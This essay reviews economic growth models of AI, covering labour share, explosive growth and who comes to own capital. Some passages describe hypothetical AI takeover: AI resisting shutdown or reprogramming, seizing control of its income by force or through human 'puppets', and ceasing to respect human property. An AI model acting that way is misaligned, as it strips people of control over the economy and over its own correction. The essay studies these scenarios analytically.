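The argument from comparative advantage has particularly influenced how economists see the future of human work. On this argument, people will still have something to sell even if AI is better than they are at everything, because trade depends on comparative advantage, the ability to do something while giving up less of other things than others would.

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can do 20 units of research or 10 units of paperwork, and a person can do 1 unit of research or 5 of paperwork. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 2 units of research for each unit of paperwork it does, while the person gives up only 0.2. If they trade paperwork for research at one to one, the person gets 5 units of research for an hour's work instead of 1. The AI gives 5 units of research for 5 units of paperwork, which would have taken it half an hour, long enough to do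 10 units of research.

Kulveit replies that this reasoning assumes the AI can do only one task at a time. Its time is then valuable because an hour spent on paperwork is an hour not spent on research. If someone can start another copy, the research continues and the only cost of the paperwork is running that copy. A copy that costs $1 an hour and does 10 units of paperwork in that time charges the equivalent of 10 cents a unit, so a person who does 5 units an hour can earn at most 50 cents an hour. If the copy's running cost falls to 10 cents an hour, the person's maximum wage falls to 5 cents.

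The theorem of comparative advantage is still true in this case, as Kulveit says, but it no longer implies that people can earn a living. He thinks it is consistent with human labour being priced at one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage, which would be less than a tenth of a cent an hour at the US federal minimum of $7.25. At that level, small frictions are enough to end employment altogether. Five-year-olds also have a comparative advantage in something, but almost nobody employs them. People who can't work at machine speed, or can't follow how AI systems communicate with each other, could be in the same position.

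Copies need chips and electricity, however, so the opportunity cost moves from the AI's time to the hardware. If an hour of computing could produce research worth $100, nobody would sell that hour for $1. Paperwork done by AI would then cost $10 a unit, and a person could earn up to $50 an hour. The disagreement is therefore about whether computing power becomes plentiful relative to its valuable uses. Epoch AI's figures show the quantity rising very fast, but they don't show what happens to the price, since demand may rise too.

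Some work might also survive because buyers want a human to do it. Readers of Kulveit's essay suggested modelling for artists, and positions of great authority that a taboo might keep AI out of. But comparative advantage is a theory of who does which work, and there could be full employment even if AI took over.

### Dividing inputs into hardware and software

Some economists have responded to the problem by redrawing the categories. In the hardware–software framework, which Growiec developed with colleagues, the dividing line runs between physical action and information, and human beings fall on both sides of it. Growiec and Prettner write it as

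Y = F(X, S), with X = F₁(K, L) and S = F₂(H, Ψ)

Hardware (X) is everything that performs physical action, and consists of machines and computers (K) and human muscle (L). Software (S) is everything that supplies the instructions, and consists of human thinking (H) and digital software (Ψ). In a delivery firm, for example, the standard model counts the driver as labour, and the van and its navigation program as capital. The new framework groups the van with the driver's arms and legs as hardware, and the program with the driver's judgement as software.

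The regrouping matters because the framework treats hardware and software as complements. A delivery, for example, needs both a van and instructions. Within each group, people and machines can replace each other, at least once AI is good enough to do all the thinking. Human thinking therefore becomes more valuable when there is more hardware to direct and less valuable when there is more digital software to compete with, although the standard model would count both as more capital.

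Growiec and Prettner also assume that the two kinds of thinking grow for different reasons. Human thinking depends on the number of people and their skills. Digital software depends on the efficiency of its algorithms and the computing power it runs on, which is part of K. Suppose people and programs each supply 100 units of S. If computing power doubles and the population stays the same, programs supply 200 units and the human share of S drops from a half to a third. Once programs can do all of the thinking, the supply of human thinking no longer limits growth.

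The framework comes closer to representing control than the standard model does, because Growiec and Prettner count managerial, political and military decisions among the tasks that production requires. They assign decisions made by people to H and those made by programs to Ψ. They infer that an economy can't reach the highest growth rates until AI has taken over such decisions.

But F₂ adds up amounts of thinking and has no term for its purpose. A program that carries out a board's wishes can add the same amount to Ψ as one that overrides the board. The function also has the same form whether the directors could take back their power tomorrow or have lost it for good, and it doesn't make software the owner of anything. The takeover in Growiec and Prettner's paper therefore comes from outside F, from their separate choice of the AI's goal.

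### Artificial labour as a third input

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, keep capital and labour and add a third input, artificial labour, which they write as Λ. It does tasks that would otherwise need people, but investors can produce it, accumulate it and own it. Their production function is

Y = K^α M^(1−α), with M = [(1 − β) a^θ L^ρ + β Λ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

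M is a combined measure of human and artificial labour. β is the fraction of tasks automated, a^θ measures how much AI helps people with the remaining tasks, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how easily artificial labour replaces human labour. Capital always earns the fraction α of output, and human and artificial labour share the rest.

The question is when automation can pay for itself. Building more AI takes investment, investment takes saving, and some of the saving comes out of wages, which automation may reduce. Edhan and Hellman define breakaway as the point at which saving out of capital income and artificial-labour income covers the whole cost of maintaining the system and automating further:

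σ_K Y_K + σ_Λ Y_Λ ≥ T

Each σ is the fraction of an income that its recipients save, and T is the investment required. Suppose that in an economy with an output of 1,000, capital earns 400, artificial labour 300 and people 300. If T is 240 and the owners of capital and artificial labour save 30% of their income, they provide 210, and workers' savings have to supply the other 30. If automation then shifts 100 of income from people to artificial labour, the owners' income rises to 800 and their saving to 240, which is enough without workers' savings, even though output hasn't grown. Edhan and Hellman prove that further automation can strengthen breakaway even while it lowers output, if it moves enough income to the owners.

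Breakaway can also be temporary. In the simplest version of the model, automating at a given pace costs 25 times as much when 98% of tasks are already automated as when 50% are, so the owners' savings may no longer cover the cost unless the required pace slows.

More artificial labour can raise or lower wages. It raises total human labour income if ρ is below 1 − α, which is two thirds when α is one third, and lowers it if ρ is above that. With α at one third and artificial labour accounting for half of M^ρ, 10% more artificial labour raises human labour income by about 0.8% when ρ is 0.5 and cuts it by about 0.6% when ρ is 0.8. In a model that simply puts AI in K, with a Cobb–Douglas function, more AI always raises wages.

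Automation eliminates jobs more slowly than tasks, because a job still needs a person as long as any of its core tasks does. If every job has five core tasks and 90% of all tasks, chosen at random, are automated, about 41% of jobs still need a person. Edhan and Hellman find that as automation nears completion, total labour income can go to zero while average pay in the remaining jobs rises.

In the model, automation gains "financial autonomy" and breaks free of workers when it no longer depends on their savings, not when it escapes human control. Artificial labour has owners, who receive its income and decide how much to save, and in the last part of the paper an investor chooses how fast to stop relying on workers' money. Even in an economy far past breakaway, pension funds could own every unit of Λ. The result does have some implications for power among people, since wage earners would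 lose whatever influence they had as a source of finance.

### Tool World and Agent World

Sytsma moves AI all the way into the labour term. The RAND study compares two futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people to work and do research. In Agent World, it can replace them:

Tool World: Y = K^α (A L_H)^(1−α)

Agent World: Y = K^α [A (L_H + ω L_AI)]^(1−α)

L_H is the number of human workers, L_AI is the number of AI agents, A is the level of technology, and ω is the number of people whose work one agent can do. Sytsma varies ω from 1 to 10. Firms get agents by buying computing hardware, and the number of agents is proportional to the amount of hardware in stock. The price of hardware falls by 15% a year, so by 2045 the same money buys about 26 times as much. Agents also work as researchers, which makes A grow faster.

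Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain parameters.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045, relative to Tool World | – | 1.00 | 3.55 |

A few extreme runs account for much of the estimate that Agent World's economy would be 3.55 times the size of Tool World's after 20 years. At Agent World's median growth rate, it would be about 1.65 times the size. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of runs. The result depends most on how many agents a unit of computing power can support. Sytsma calls this number highly speculative and varies it by a factor of 1,000.

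Classifying AI as labour also changes what the labour share means. Sytsma sets α at 0.35, so "labour" earns 65% of output in both worlds if each input earns its marginal product. With 100 people and 300 agents of equal ability, people would earn a quarter of that, or about 16% of output. If statisticians counted agents as workers, the reported labour share would stay at 65% even as people's share fell.

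Sytsma describes the AI agents as fully autonomous, which in the equations means that their labour, ω L_AI, is added to human labour, L_H. The agents choose nothing and own nothing, and firms decide how many to have, although the names of the two worlds suggest a difference in who is in charge. Sytsma writes that "my model has no notion of AI misbehavior or catastrophe." Sytsma assumes that people have solved AI alignment and control, and acknowledges that the results would mean something different if the agents' interests diverged from ours or if they kept the returns from their work.

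Sytsma weighs safety against the extra growth only afterwards, outside the model. Sytsma calculates that Tool World would be the better choice if its unmodelled benefits, such as safety, were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times GDP in 2025, depending on how much society dislikes risk. This benchmark is useful, but readers have to estimate the danger themselves.

### The same equations with different owners

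Giving artificial labour its own category, as Edhan and Hellman's model does, isn't enough to distinguish human ownership of that labour from AI ownership. Suppose that AI systems own the artificial labour. Y_Λ is then the income that AI receives, and σ_Λ is the fraction that AI saves. If that fraction is the same as before, the equations don't change, and neither do output, wages or the date of breakaway. One could make the same substitution in Agent World, which doesn't specify who spends the agents' earnings.

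Giving AI's earnings a separate term is still better than including them in RK, because one can at least ask who receives them. But reclassifying AI changes only a model's predictions about wages and growth. To represent people losing control, the model would also need an equation for how income or decisions pass from people to AI, and none of the three frameworks has one.

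## Balanced growth and essential human work

Whether production is possible without people depends on the shape of the production function, so moving AI from one input to another doesn't settle it. Economists usually choose a shape that reproduces the growth of the industrial era, in which most income has come from human work.

### Why the labour share stays constant

In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that in industrial economies, output per person grew at a roughly constant rate over the long run and the labour share stayed roughly constant. Trammell and Korinek call these regularities cornerstones of growth theory and note that they have held up well across countries and in later decades. Economists therefore tend to want models that settle into balanced growth, which Korinek and Suh (2024) define in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* as a path on which output and capital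 grow at a constant rate and each factor's share of income stays the same.

In 1961 Hirofumi Uzawa worked out what technical progress must look like for growth to be balanced. Suppose that output and capital both double while the number of workers stays the same. Under constant returns to scale, the old technology would also have doubled output if both capital and the number of workers had doubled. So the economy now produces what the old technology would have produced with twice as many workers. Whatever inventors actually did, the result is the same as if each worker had become twice as productive, and one can write

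Y = F(K, BL)

where B is the productivity of a worker and grows as fast as output per worker. Economists call this labour-augmenting progress.

K and BL then grow at the same rate, so the extra output from one more machine and capital's share of income both stay constant. For example, if capital is worth three years' output and earns 11% a year, its share of output is 33% and labour's is 67%. After a century of growth at 2% a year, output per worker and wages are both about 7.2 times as high, and labour's share is still 67%.

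Trammell and Korinek explain why real economies might behave like this. Investment can add machines but not people, so labour is the scarcer input, and inventions that let each worker do more tend to be the most profitable.

A modeller who requires balanced growth with a positive labour share has therefore guaranteed people a permanent share of income before adding AI to the model. Even if AI systems owned every machine in the example, people would still earn 67% of output as wages. In most such models, output is also zero without human work, which excludes an economy that carries on without people. It doesn't ensure that people are in charge, since plantations also depended on the work of enslaved people.

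The regularities are fairly recent, however. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes an agrarian economy as Y = A F(T, L), where A is technology, T is land and L is labour. Land was scarce, and population grew until wages fell to subsistence. Labour became the bottleneck only in the industrial age, when output in advanced countries grew about twentyfold. If machines M can do everything that people do, the function becomes Y = A F(K, L + M), where K is capital, and Korinek sees no reason for labour to keep its special position.

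### A worked example

A simple function shows how much depends on whether AI can replace human thinking or only assist it:

Y = 2KS/(K + S)

K is the stock of machines, and S is cognitive input, meaning all the thinking used in production, whether humans or AI do it. The two are complements, so a shortage of either limits output, however plentiful the other is. If every input earns its marginal product, a unit of S earns 2K²/(K + S)², and S as a whole earns the fraction K/(K + S) of output.

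The table keeps K at 100 and human work at one unit. In the second row, 99 units of AI need human thinking alongside them, so the calculation combines the two the same way it combines K and S. In the third row, AI is a perfect substitute for human thinking, so the calculation adds the two.

| Source of cognitive input | S | Output | Human wages | Human share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
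| One unit of human work | 1 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 99% |
| The same, with 99 units of AI that need people | 1.98 | 3.88 | 3.77 | 97% |
| The same, with 99 units of AI that can replace people | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

Without AI, people earn almost all income because their thinking is so scarce. A million units of K would raise output only from 1.98 to just under 2. AI that needs people roughly doubles output and wages, but output cannot exceed 4 even with unlimited machines and AI of this kind.

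AI that can replace people raises output about fiftyfold and cuts wages by three quarters. If people stopped working, output would fall from 100 to about 99.5, whereas in the other two cases it would fall to zero. Workers earn only about 0.5 of the 100 units of income, and the owners of the machines and the AI receive the rest. Growth also no longer requires inventions that make workers more productive, because investors can nearly double output by doubling both capital and the amount of AI.

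Land or energy could still become a bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%, and model them as an input that cannot grow but that other inputs can partly replace. In their equations, the growth rate equals the rate of technical progress divided by the combined income share of the inputs that investment cannot increase. With technical progress of 1% a year and a labour share of two thirds, the economy grows by 1.5% a year. If machines replace labour and the only fixed input is natural resources, with a 5% share, it grows by 20% a year.

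### Small gains when most work stays human

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives the best-known low estimate of AI's effect on growth. Acemoglu divides production into tasks and applies a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in one task raises total productivity by the saving multiplied by the task's share of the economy. If a task accounts for 1% of GDP and AI makes it 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.1%.

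In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would meaningfully affect only about 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within a decade, and took the average productivity gain from existing studies to be about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a total gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or roughly 0.06% a year. GDP rises somewhat more than productivity, by 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

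These inputs describe the AI tools of 2024 or earlier, and both could now be far too low. If AI halved the cost of half of all tasks, the same multiplication would give a gain of 25% over ten years, though Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes and becomes less reliable when the savings are this large. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the 2024 working paper, lists four ways in which AI could raise productivity in Acemoglu's framework, including taking over more tasks and complementing the people who do the others. People remain necessary in all of these calculations, even with higher inputs, and the result is always a percentage to add to ordinary growth.

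### Models in which machines can do everything

Korinek and Suh allow for both balanced growth and its breakdown in their model. They treat tasks as complements and rank them by how much computing each would take. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a threshold that rises over time.

In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario, human tasks can be arbitrarily complex. The fraction that machines cannot do shrinks by 1% a year, and output and wages both grow by about 2% a year. People keep a stable share of income because the tasks left to them become more valuable as everything else becomes plentiful. With the paper's parameters, growth stays balanced as long as this fraction shrinks by no more than 9% a year. If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, automation proceeds faster than capital accumulates and the labour share goes to zero, even though some human tasks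 always remain.

In the "baseline AGI" scenario, task complexity is limited, and machines can do every task within 20 years. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the tasks that people can.) Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. Output ends up growing by 18% a year, which follows from the standard household's saving rule, (F_K − δ − ρ)/η. Once machines can do everything, an extra unit of capital always adds 0.5 units of output (F_K), so the growth rate is (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04)/2 = 0.18. In a faster scenario, with full automation in five years, wages collapse after about three. In another, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains and wages recover after about nine years.

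Control doesn't change hands in any of these scenarios. In the simplest version of the model, the household supplies its labour and capital and "makes no interesting economic decisions". In the version with growth, it decides how much to save. Full automation changes how much the household earns from labour and from capital, but the household still owns the machines.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, goes further by explicitly automating decisions. He assumes that computers could do all work without human guidance. He divides work into bottlenecks, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and accessory work, which need not. He suggests that bottlenecks may include energy production, scientific research, national security and "decision making", while arts and crafts, hospitality and judicial work may be accessory.

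As computing power grows, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, while people may keep some accessory work. Output becomes

Y = A(Q + Q_H)

where Q is computing power and Q_H is roughly the computing power it would take to reproduce what people do. Wages settle at the value of the computing that people's work saves, and in total they are higher than before AGI, unless people and machines compete for some scarce resource. Output keeps growing as fast as computing power, so the labour share goes to zero. If AI also does research, growth is faster: with computing power growing by 20% a year and ideas becoming harder to find at the rate β = 2, output grows by 20% × (1 + 1/2), or 30%. It doesn't become infinite in finite time.

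The labour share could take a while to fall. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. At 10¹⁷ operations per brain, 8 billion people perform 8 × 10²⁶ a second, about 800,000 times as many as the computers. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for the past year, computers would take about 14 years to match human brains, and only then would the labour share in Restrepo's equation fall to a half.

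Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), adds the engineering of AI to a standard growth model. Investment buys chips and better algorithms, which let AI do more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Investors can thus accumulate a substitute for human labour in a growing share of tasks. Growth can therefore accelerate during automation, but it tends to level off once AI can do every task. Output is then roughly proportional to capital, and nothing else in the model can accelerate growth because the general level of technology is held constant.

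One reason for holding technology constant is that growth could accelerate without limit if AI improved it. A household that expects infinite consumption has no well-defined best plan, so the standard way of modelling human goals also restricts how fast the economy can grow. Users of *GATE* can change the cost of chips, the returns to research and the difficulty of automation, and can cap the size of AI training runs. But no setting changes the goal of the social planner, who chooses investment to maximise the consumption of a representative household.

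All three models drop balanced growth, but this doesn't make a takeover possible in any of them. Restrepo's model comes closest because computers make decisions in it, but an automated decision only adds to output, just as an automated delivery does. The owners of computing power still receive the income, which Restrepo proposes governments could share through universal dividends.

### The argument that explosive growth requires takeover

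Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak. They calculate that growth can exceed this rate even without any improvement in technology if an AI system that does one worker's job costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the fraction of output that the economy saves. They roughly estimate that such a system would cost $15,000, in which case a saving rate of about 20% would be enough. They give widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century a probability of about 50%, but warn against confidence in that estimate.

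Growiec and Prettner argue that a growth explosion requires an AI takeover, because they count high-level decisions among the tasks that production requires. As long as people make these decisions, their slowness holds back everything else. Growth can speed up tenfold or more only if machines do all the work in production or in research, including making the decisions. Growiec and Prettner conclude that if transformative AI arrives and people stay in charge, growth will rise but not explode.

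If the argument is correct, an economy with explosive growth must have had a takeover, but an economy growing at 2% a year could have had one too.

**Decisions as tasks.** Much of a manager's work, such as forecasting demand or comparing suppliers, serves an aim that somebody has already chosen, and a machine could clearly do it. Choosing the aim may be different, and Restrepo's distinction offers a way to test this. A company with a million AI workers needs far more scheduling than a company with ten, but its owners may need no more time to decide that it should make medicines rather than weapons. If so, choosing aims is accessory work, and people could keep doing it without holding back growth.

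A fast-growing economy would produce new goods, dangers and disputes, and people might have to make many more choices about what they want. Restrepo lists decision making as a possible example of a bottleneck, but he doesn't separate choosing aims from choosing means.

How much human decisions slow an economy depends on how often it has to wait for them. Suppose an AI system completes each step of a project in an hour, then waits an hour for a manager's approval. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, each step takes six minutes but the approval still takes an hour, so the project moves less than twice as fast and spends 91% of its time waiting. A company in this position has a strong reason to drop the approvals. But if the manager instead stops the project for one day a month to review its direction, the delay is only about 3%, and making the AI faster doesn't increase it. Growiec and Prettner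 are right about people who must approve every step, but they don't show that all human authority takes this form.

**The need for full automation.** Korinek and Suh prove a result that conflicts with this part of the argument. In a version of their model with research, output goes to infinity in finite time once

Γ / [(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1

Here Γ is the fraction of research tasks that machines can do, Φ is the fraction of production tasks they can do, and θ measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders new discoveries. If machines can do half of research and 80% of production, and θ is zero, the left side is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Growth explodes and wages go to infinity, although people still do half of the research tasks and a fifth of the production tasks.

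The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about how easily machines can make up for scarce human work. Korinek and Suh use a Cobb–Douglas function for this result. Output is then zero without people, but enough machines can compensate for any shortage of them, so output has no upper limit. Growiec and Prettner assume that tasks only people can do are stronger complements to the rest, as in the second row of the worked example, where output could never exceed 4. Korinek and Suh make a similar assumption in their main model and say they relaxed it to keep the mathematics manageable. The need for full automation therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution between human decisions and everything else, which nobody has measured for an economy with advanced AI.

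The automation of research itself is further along. The independent evaluator METR examined the AI company Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

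In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra (2026), a METR employee who did not work on the review, concluded in the post *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had also crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Cotra notes that Anthropic said in a securities filing that week only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

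Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But METR's figures describe progress in AI models, and doubling that pace is very different from growing the whole economy ten times as fast. The figures show that AI can speed up research considerably while people still take part in it. They also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, unlike choosing what a research programme is for.

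Even if AI had to make every high-level decision, it would not have taken over as long as people could take the power back. People could delegate execution and still choose the goals. In their survey, Korinek and Trammell note Korinek's conjecture that human oversight "as the ultimate arbiter of values" may remain a job even after full automation.

This reply works best when people can state their goals clearly and rarely need to revise them. Growiec and Prettner doubt that they can, since people learn what they want partly by seeing the side effects of their actions. Faster growth leaves less time for this learning. Over a four-year election cycle, an economy expands by about 8% if it grows at 2% a year and nearly triples if it grows at 30%. At the faster rate, people would need an election about every three and a half months to vote as often per doubling of output. They could use AI advisers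 to keep up, but would then depend on AI to understand the choices as well as to carry them out.

Competition is a further difficulty. Growiec and Prettner expect that somebody will eventually seize any large gains that human control leaves unused. Korinek and Suh illustrate how large those gains could become by considering a government that limits automation to maximise wage growth. They mention judges and lawmakers as jobs that society might reserve for people. The limits reduce output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy forgoes almost 100% of its potential output. Erdil and Besiroglu think that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that doing so would generally require lasting global coordination.

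However, the government in that calculation keeps a large amount of ordinary work for people. A company or country that kept only the right to set and change goals might give up far less and fall only slightly behind its rivals. Growiec and Prettner have another reason to expect people to lose this right. They argue that a powerful AI with open-ended goals would resist being switched off or reprogrammed. Such resistance would turn delegation into takeover at any rate of growth, but it doesn't follow from the slowness of human decisions.

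## Human ownership of capital: all income returns to people

In models of full automation, people can lose their wages and still receive all the income, because they own the machines. The household's budget constraint, the equation that limits what it can spend, guarantees this. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, write the constraint for an economy of many unequal people. Without taxes and transfers, person i faces

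c_i + k_i (next period) = w θ_i l_i + (1 + r − δ) k_i

Here c_i is consumption, k_i is the capital that the person owns, θ_i is productivity at work, l_i is hours worked and r is the rental price of capital. People spend their wages, their capital and what it earns on consumption or on capital for the next period. A second equation adds up the capital:

K = Σ m_i k_i + k_g

where m_i is the fraction of the population of type i and k_g is the government's capital. The government pays its own capital income out to people in equal amounts. Every machine therefore belongs to a person or to a government that works for people, and the sum has no term for any other owner.

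Full automation can reduce the wage w to almost nothing, but it does not change the rest of the constraint. Suppose ten people produce 100 units of output, of which 60 are wages, shared equally, and 40 are capital income. One person owns 70% of the capital, and the others share the rest equally. The rich person receives 34 units and each of the others about 7.3. If machines then do all the work and output rises to 1,000, the rich person receives 700 and each of the others about 33. The nine each receive about four and a half times as much as before, but their combined share of income has fallen from 66% to 30%. People together receive all the income in both cases, so the only remaining question about income is how it is divided among them.

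### Which people would own everything

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel take up that question in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025). They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. As long as machines need workers, adding capital lowers the return on capital and raises wages, because each worker can use only so many tools. If 100 units of capital earn 10% and 200 units earn only 4%, doubling capital cuts capital income from 10 to 8. But if robots can do the work themselves, the return on 200 units might fall only to 9%, and capital income would rise to 18. Saving by the rich would then increase capital's share of income, and nothing would correct the resulting inequality.

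Wealth is already far more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and, by Trammell and Patel's estimate, well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of those shares, and the poorest half own 1%. Housing makes up about half of the poorest half's wealth, and it doesn't help produce chips or robots. Small investors also can't easily buy into private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

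Trammell and Patel expect that if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return after full automation, the Gini coefficient for income would settle at a level such as 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich saved at a higher rate or earned higher returns, the coefficient would keep rising. Almost everything would eventually belong to those who started out richest, saved most, took the amount of risk that maximises the long-run growth of their wealth, and could commit themselves and their heirs to keep saving and investing this way.

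Their remedy is a high, progressive and preferably global tax on capital. It needs to be global because investors can put new machines wherever taxes are lowest. If an investor starts with equal holdings in two countries and reinvests all the income in one of them, then at an interest rate of 5% it takes about a decade to have twice as much there as in the other, and at 100% it takes a year.

### Replies from economists

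Brian Albrecht, an economist, argues in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that capital's share of income could rise to 70% or 80% and stop there. Unless machines are perfect substitutes for people, the share reaches 100% only if an additional machine earns more than depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting, however many machines there already are. Rapid progress makes this harder because it raises depreciation by making last year's chips obsolete. If depreciation is 30% and savers demand 3%, a machine has to earn 33% a year.

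That condition is hard to meet, but some models meet it. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation, capital always earns 50% a year before depreciation. Raising the depreciation rate from their 10% to Albrecht's 30% cuts growth from 18% a year to 8%, but the labour share still goes to zero.

Albrecht also argues that workers would end up paying a capital tax. If savers require a 4% return after tax, a 20% tax means they will finance only machines that earn at least 5% before tax. Firms then use fewer machines, and wages fall. A global tax would not prevent this, because people could still avoid it by saving less. The objection is strong for a transition in which most people still live on wages, but it weakens as wages become a small part of their income.

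The economist Garett Jones suggests that capital's share might instead fall to zero, because machines could become so abundant that, like air, they have no price. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) describes this as a thought experiment, not a prediction.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if they satisfy every material desire, and he expects people to keep paying for work because a human did it. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) examines this possibility. Even a mild taste for human performers could in theory raise the labour share to 100%, because machine-made goods would become so plentiful that people would pay little for more of them, while the number of performers per person would stay the same.

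Trammell doubts that this will happen. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches, and rivals in wars or lawsuits may keep trying to outspend each other on equipment. Going to a concert also takes time away from entertainment that may be better in every other way. The arts, entertainment and recreation sector is currently 1.1% of US GDP, and its wages are less than 0.6%. Also, if AI systems have incomes, the human taste for human work would not affect how they spend them.

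Thompson also finds it implausible that AI this capable would stay under human control and obey the property law of 2025. *Dos Capital*, a reply by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, makes this its main objection. Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but lists several they leave unstated, including that humans remain the main owners of capital. In Trammell and Patel's future, even "the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down".

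An AI system could have every trait that Trammell and Patel say will decide who ends up with most of the wealth, except being rich at the start. It could save nearly all its income, calculate the right amount of risk to take and stick to a plan for centuries. Trammell and Patel note that it may be much easier to commit an AI to a policy than a person. If AI can own property, the process that concentrates wealth in the most patient families would then concentrate it in AI systems. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to end up with all the capital in that case.

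### How capital could leave human hands

Property law relies on being able to trace a thing to its owner. Fagan (2026) points out in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that AI systems which copy themselves, govern themselves and do business independently would make this tracing harder.

Some legal scholars would let AI hold resources openly. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", companies designed to make AI agents identifiable and liable for harm. The paper's response to the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate resources and hasten humanity's disempowerment is that the returns from automating human work will go somewhere in any case, so protection against many forms of disempowerment has to be political. A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. Salib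 and Goldstein replied that much depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. Such an advantage would give people wages, but they would keep their share of capital only if they saved enough of those wages.

Capital income may stop going to people even if AI gains no new rights. Suppose a philanthropist endows a foundation to advance science and puts AI in charge of it because human trustees might waste the money. If the foundation reinvests nearly all its income, a growing stock of capital pays no income to people, even though the AI is doing what the founder asked. US foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but a foundation earning 30% a year would still grow by about 25%.

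Growiec and colleagues represent all these routes with ζ, the fraction of income that leaves the population for foreign owners or autonomous AI. They use one value, ζ_AI, for AI software and another, ζ_K, for physical capital, including computers and robots. Without taxes and transfers, people receive

Income = (1 − ζ_K) rK + wH + (1 − ζ_AI) p_AI AI

where wH is what people earn by thinking and p_AI AI is the payment for AI services. The standard model is the case in which both fractions are zero.

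Growiec and colleagues describe a sequence that begins with AI companies owned by people. In the next stage, a "dual human–TAI economy" (TAI is transformative AI), autonomous AI handles the proceeds of its own services, and ζ_AI tends to one. Managers might grant it this authority to gain market share, or it might take the authority by force. It could act as a legal person, under a right to sign contracts for its parent company, through human "puppets", or illegally. As long as it respects human property, people and AI both accumulate machines. Growiec and colleagues expect the human part of the economy to stagnate while the AI part booms, so ζ_K also tends to one.

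The order matters because hardware is scarce, while software is easy to copy, so in the long run nearly all income goes to the owners of the hardware. Suppose hardware earns 900 units, AI software 80 and human thinking 20. If AI keeps only the software income, people still receive 920. If it uses that income to build or buy hardware until it owns 90% of all hardware, people receive 110.

In the last stage, the two economies compete for energy, land or minerals, and AI may stop respecting human property. AI then decides people's incomes, which could be zero. Growiec and colleagues leave this stage out of their policy analysis, which assumes throughout that people have avoided a takeover.

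The human economy is less certain to stagnate than this sequence suggests. In the dual economy, people run their own machines with human thinking, perhaps helped by simple AI tools, so a shortage of human thinking limits their output. They would do much better if they could hire the advanced AI or buy shares in its companies. Residents of a poor country can likewise invest abroad, but Growiec and colleagues explicitly leave out income from such investments. Whether ζ_K tends to one therefore depends on whether people can invest in the fast-growing part of the economy.

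### Falling behind and becoming poorer

Suppose AI systems own 1% of all capital and people own the other 99%. AI holdings grow at a continuous rate of 30% a year and human holdings at 5%, so after t years they are e^(0.3t) and 99e^(0.05t).

| Year | AI holdings | Human holdings | Human share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 99% |
| 10 | 20 | 163 | 89% |
| 20 | 403 | 269 | 40% |
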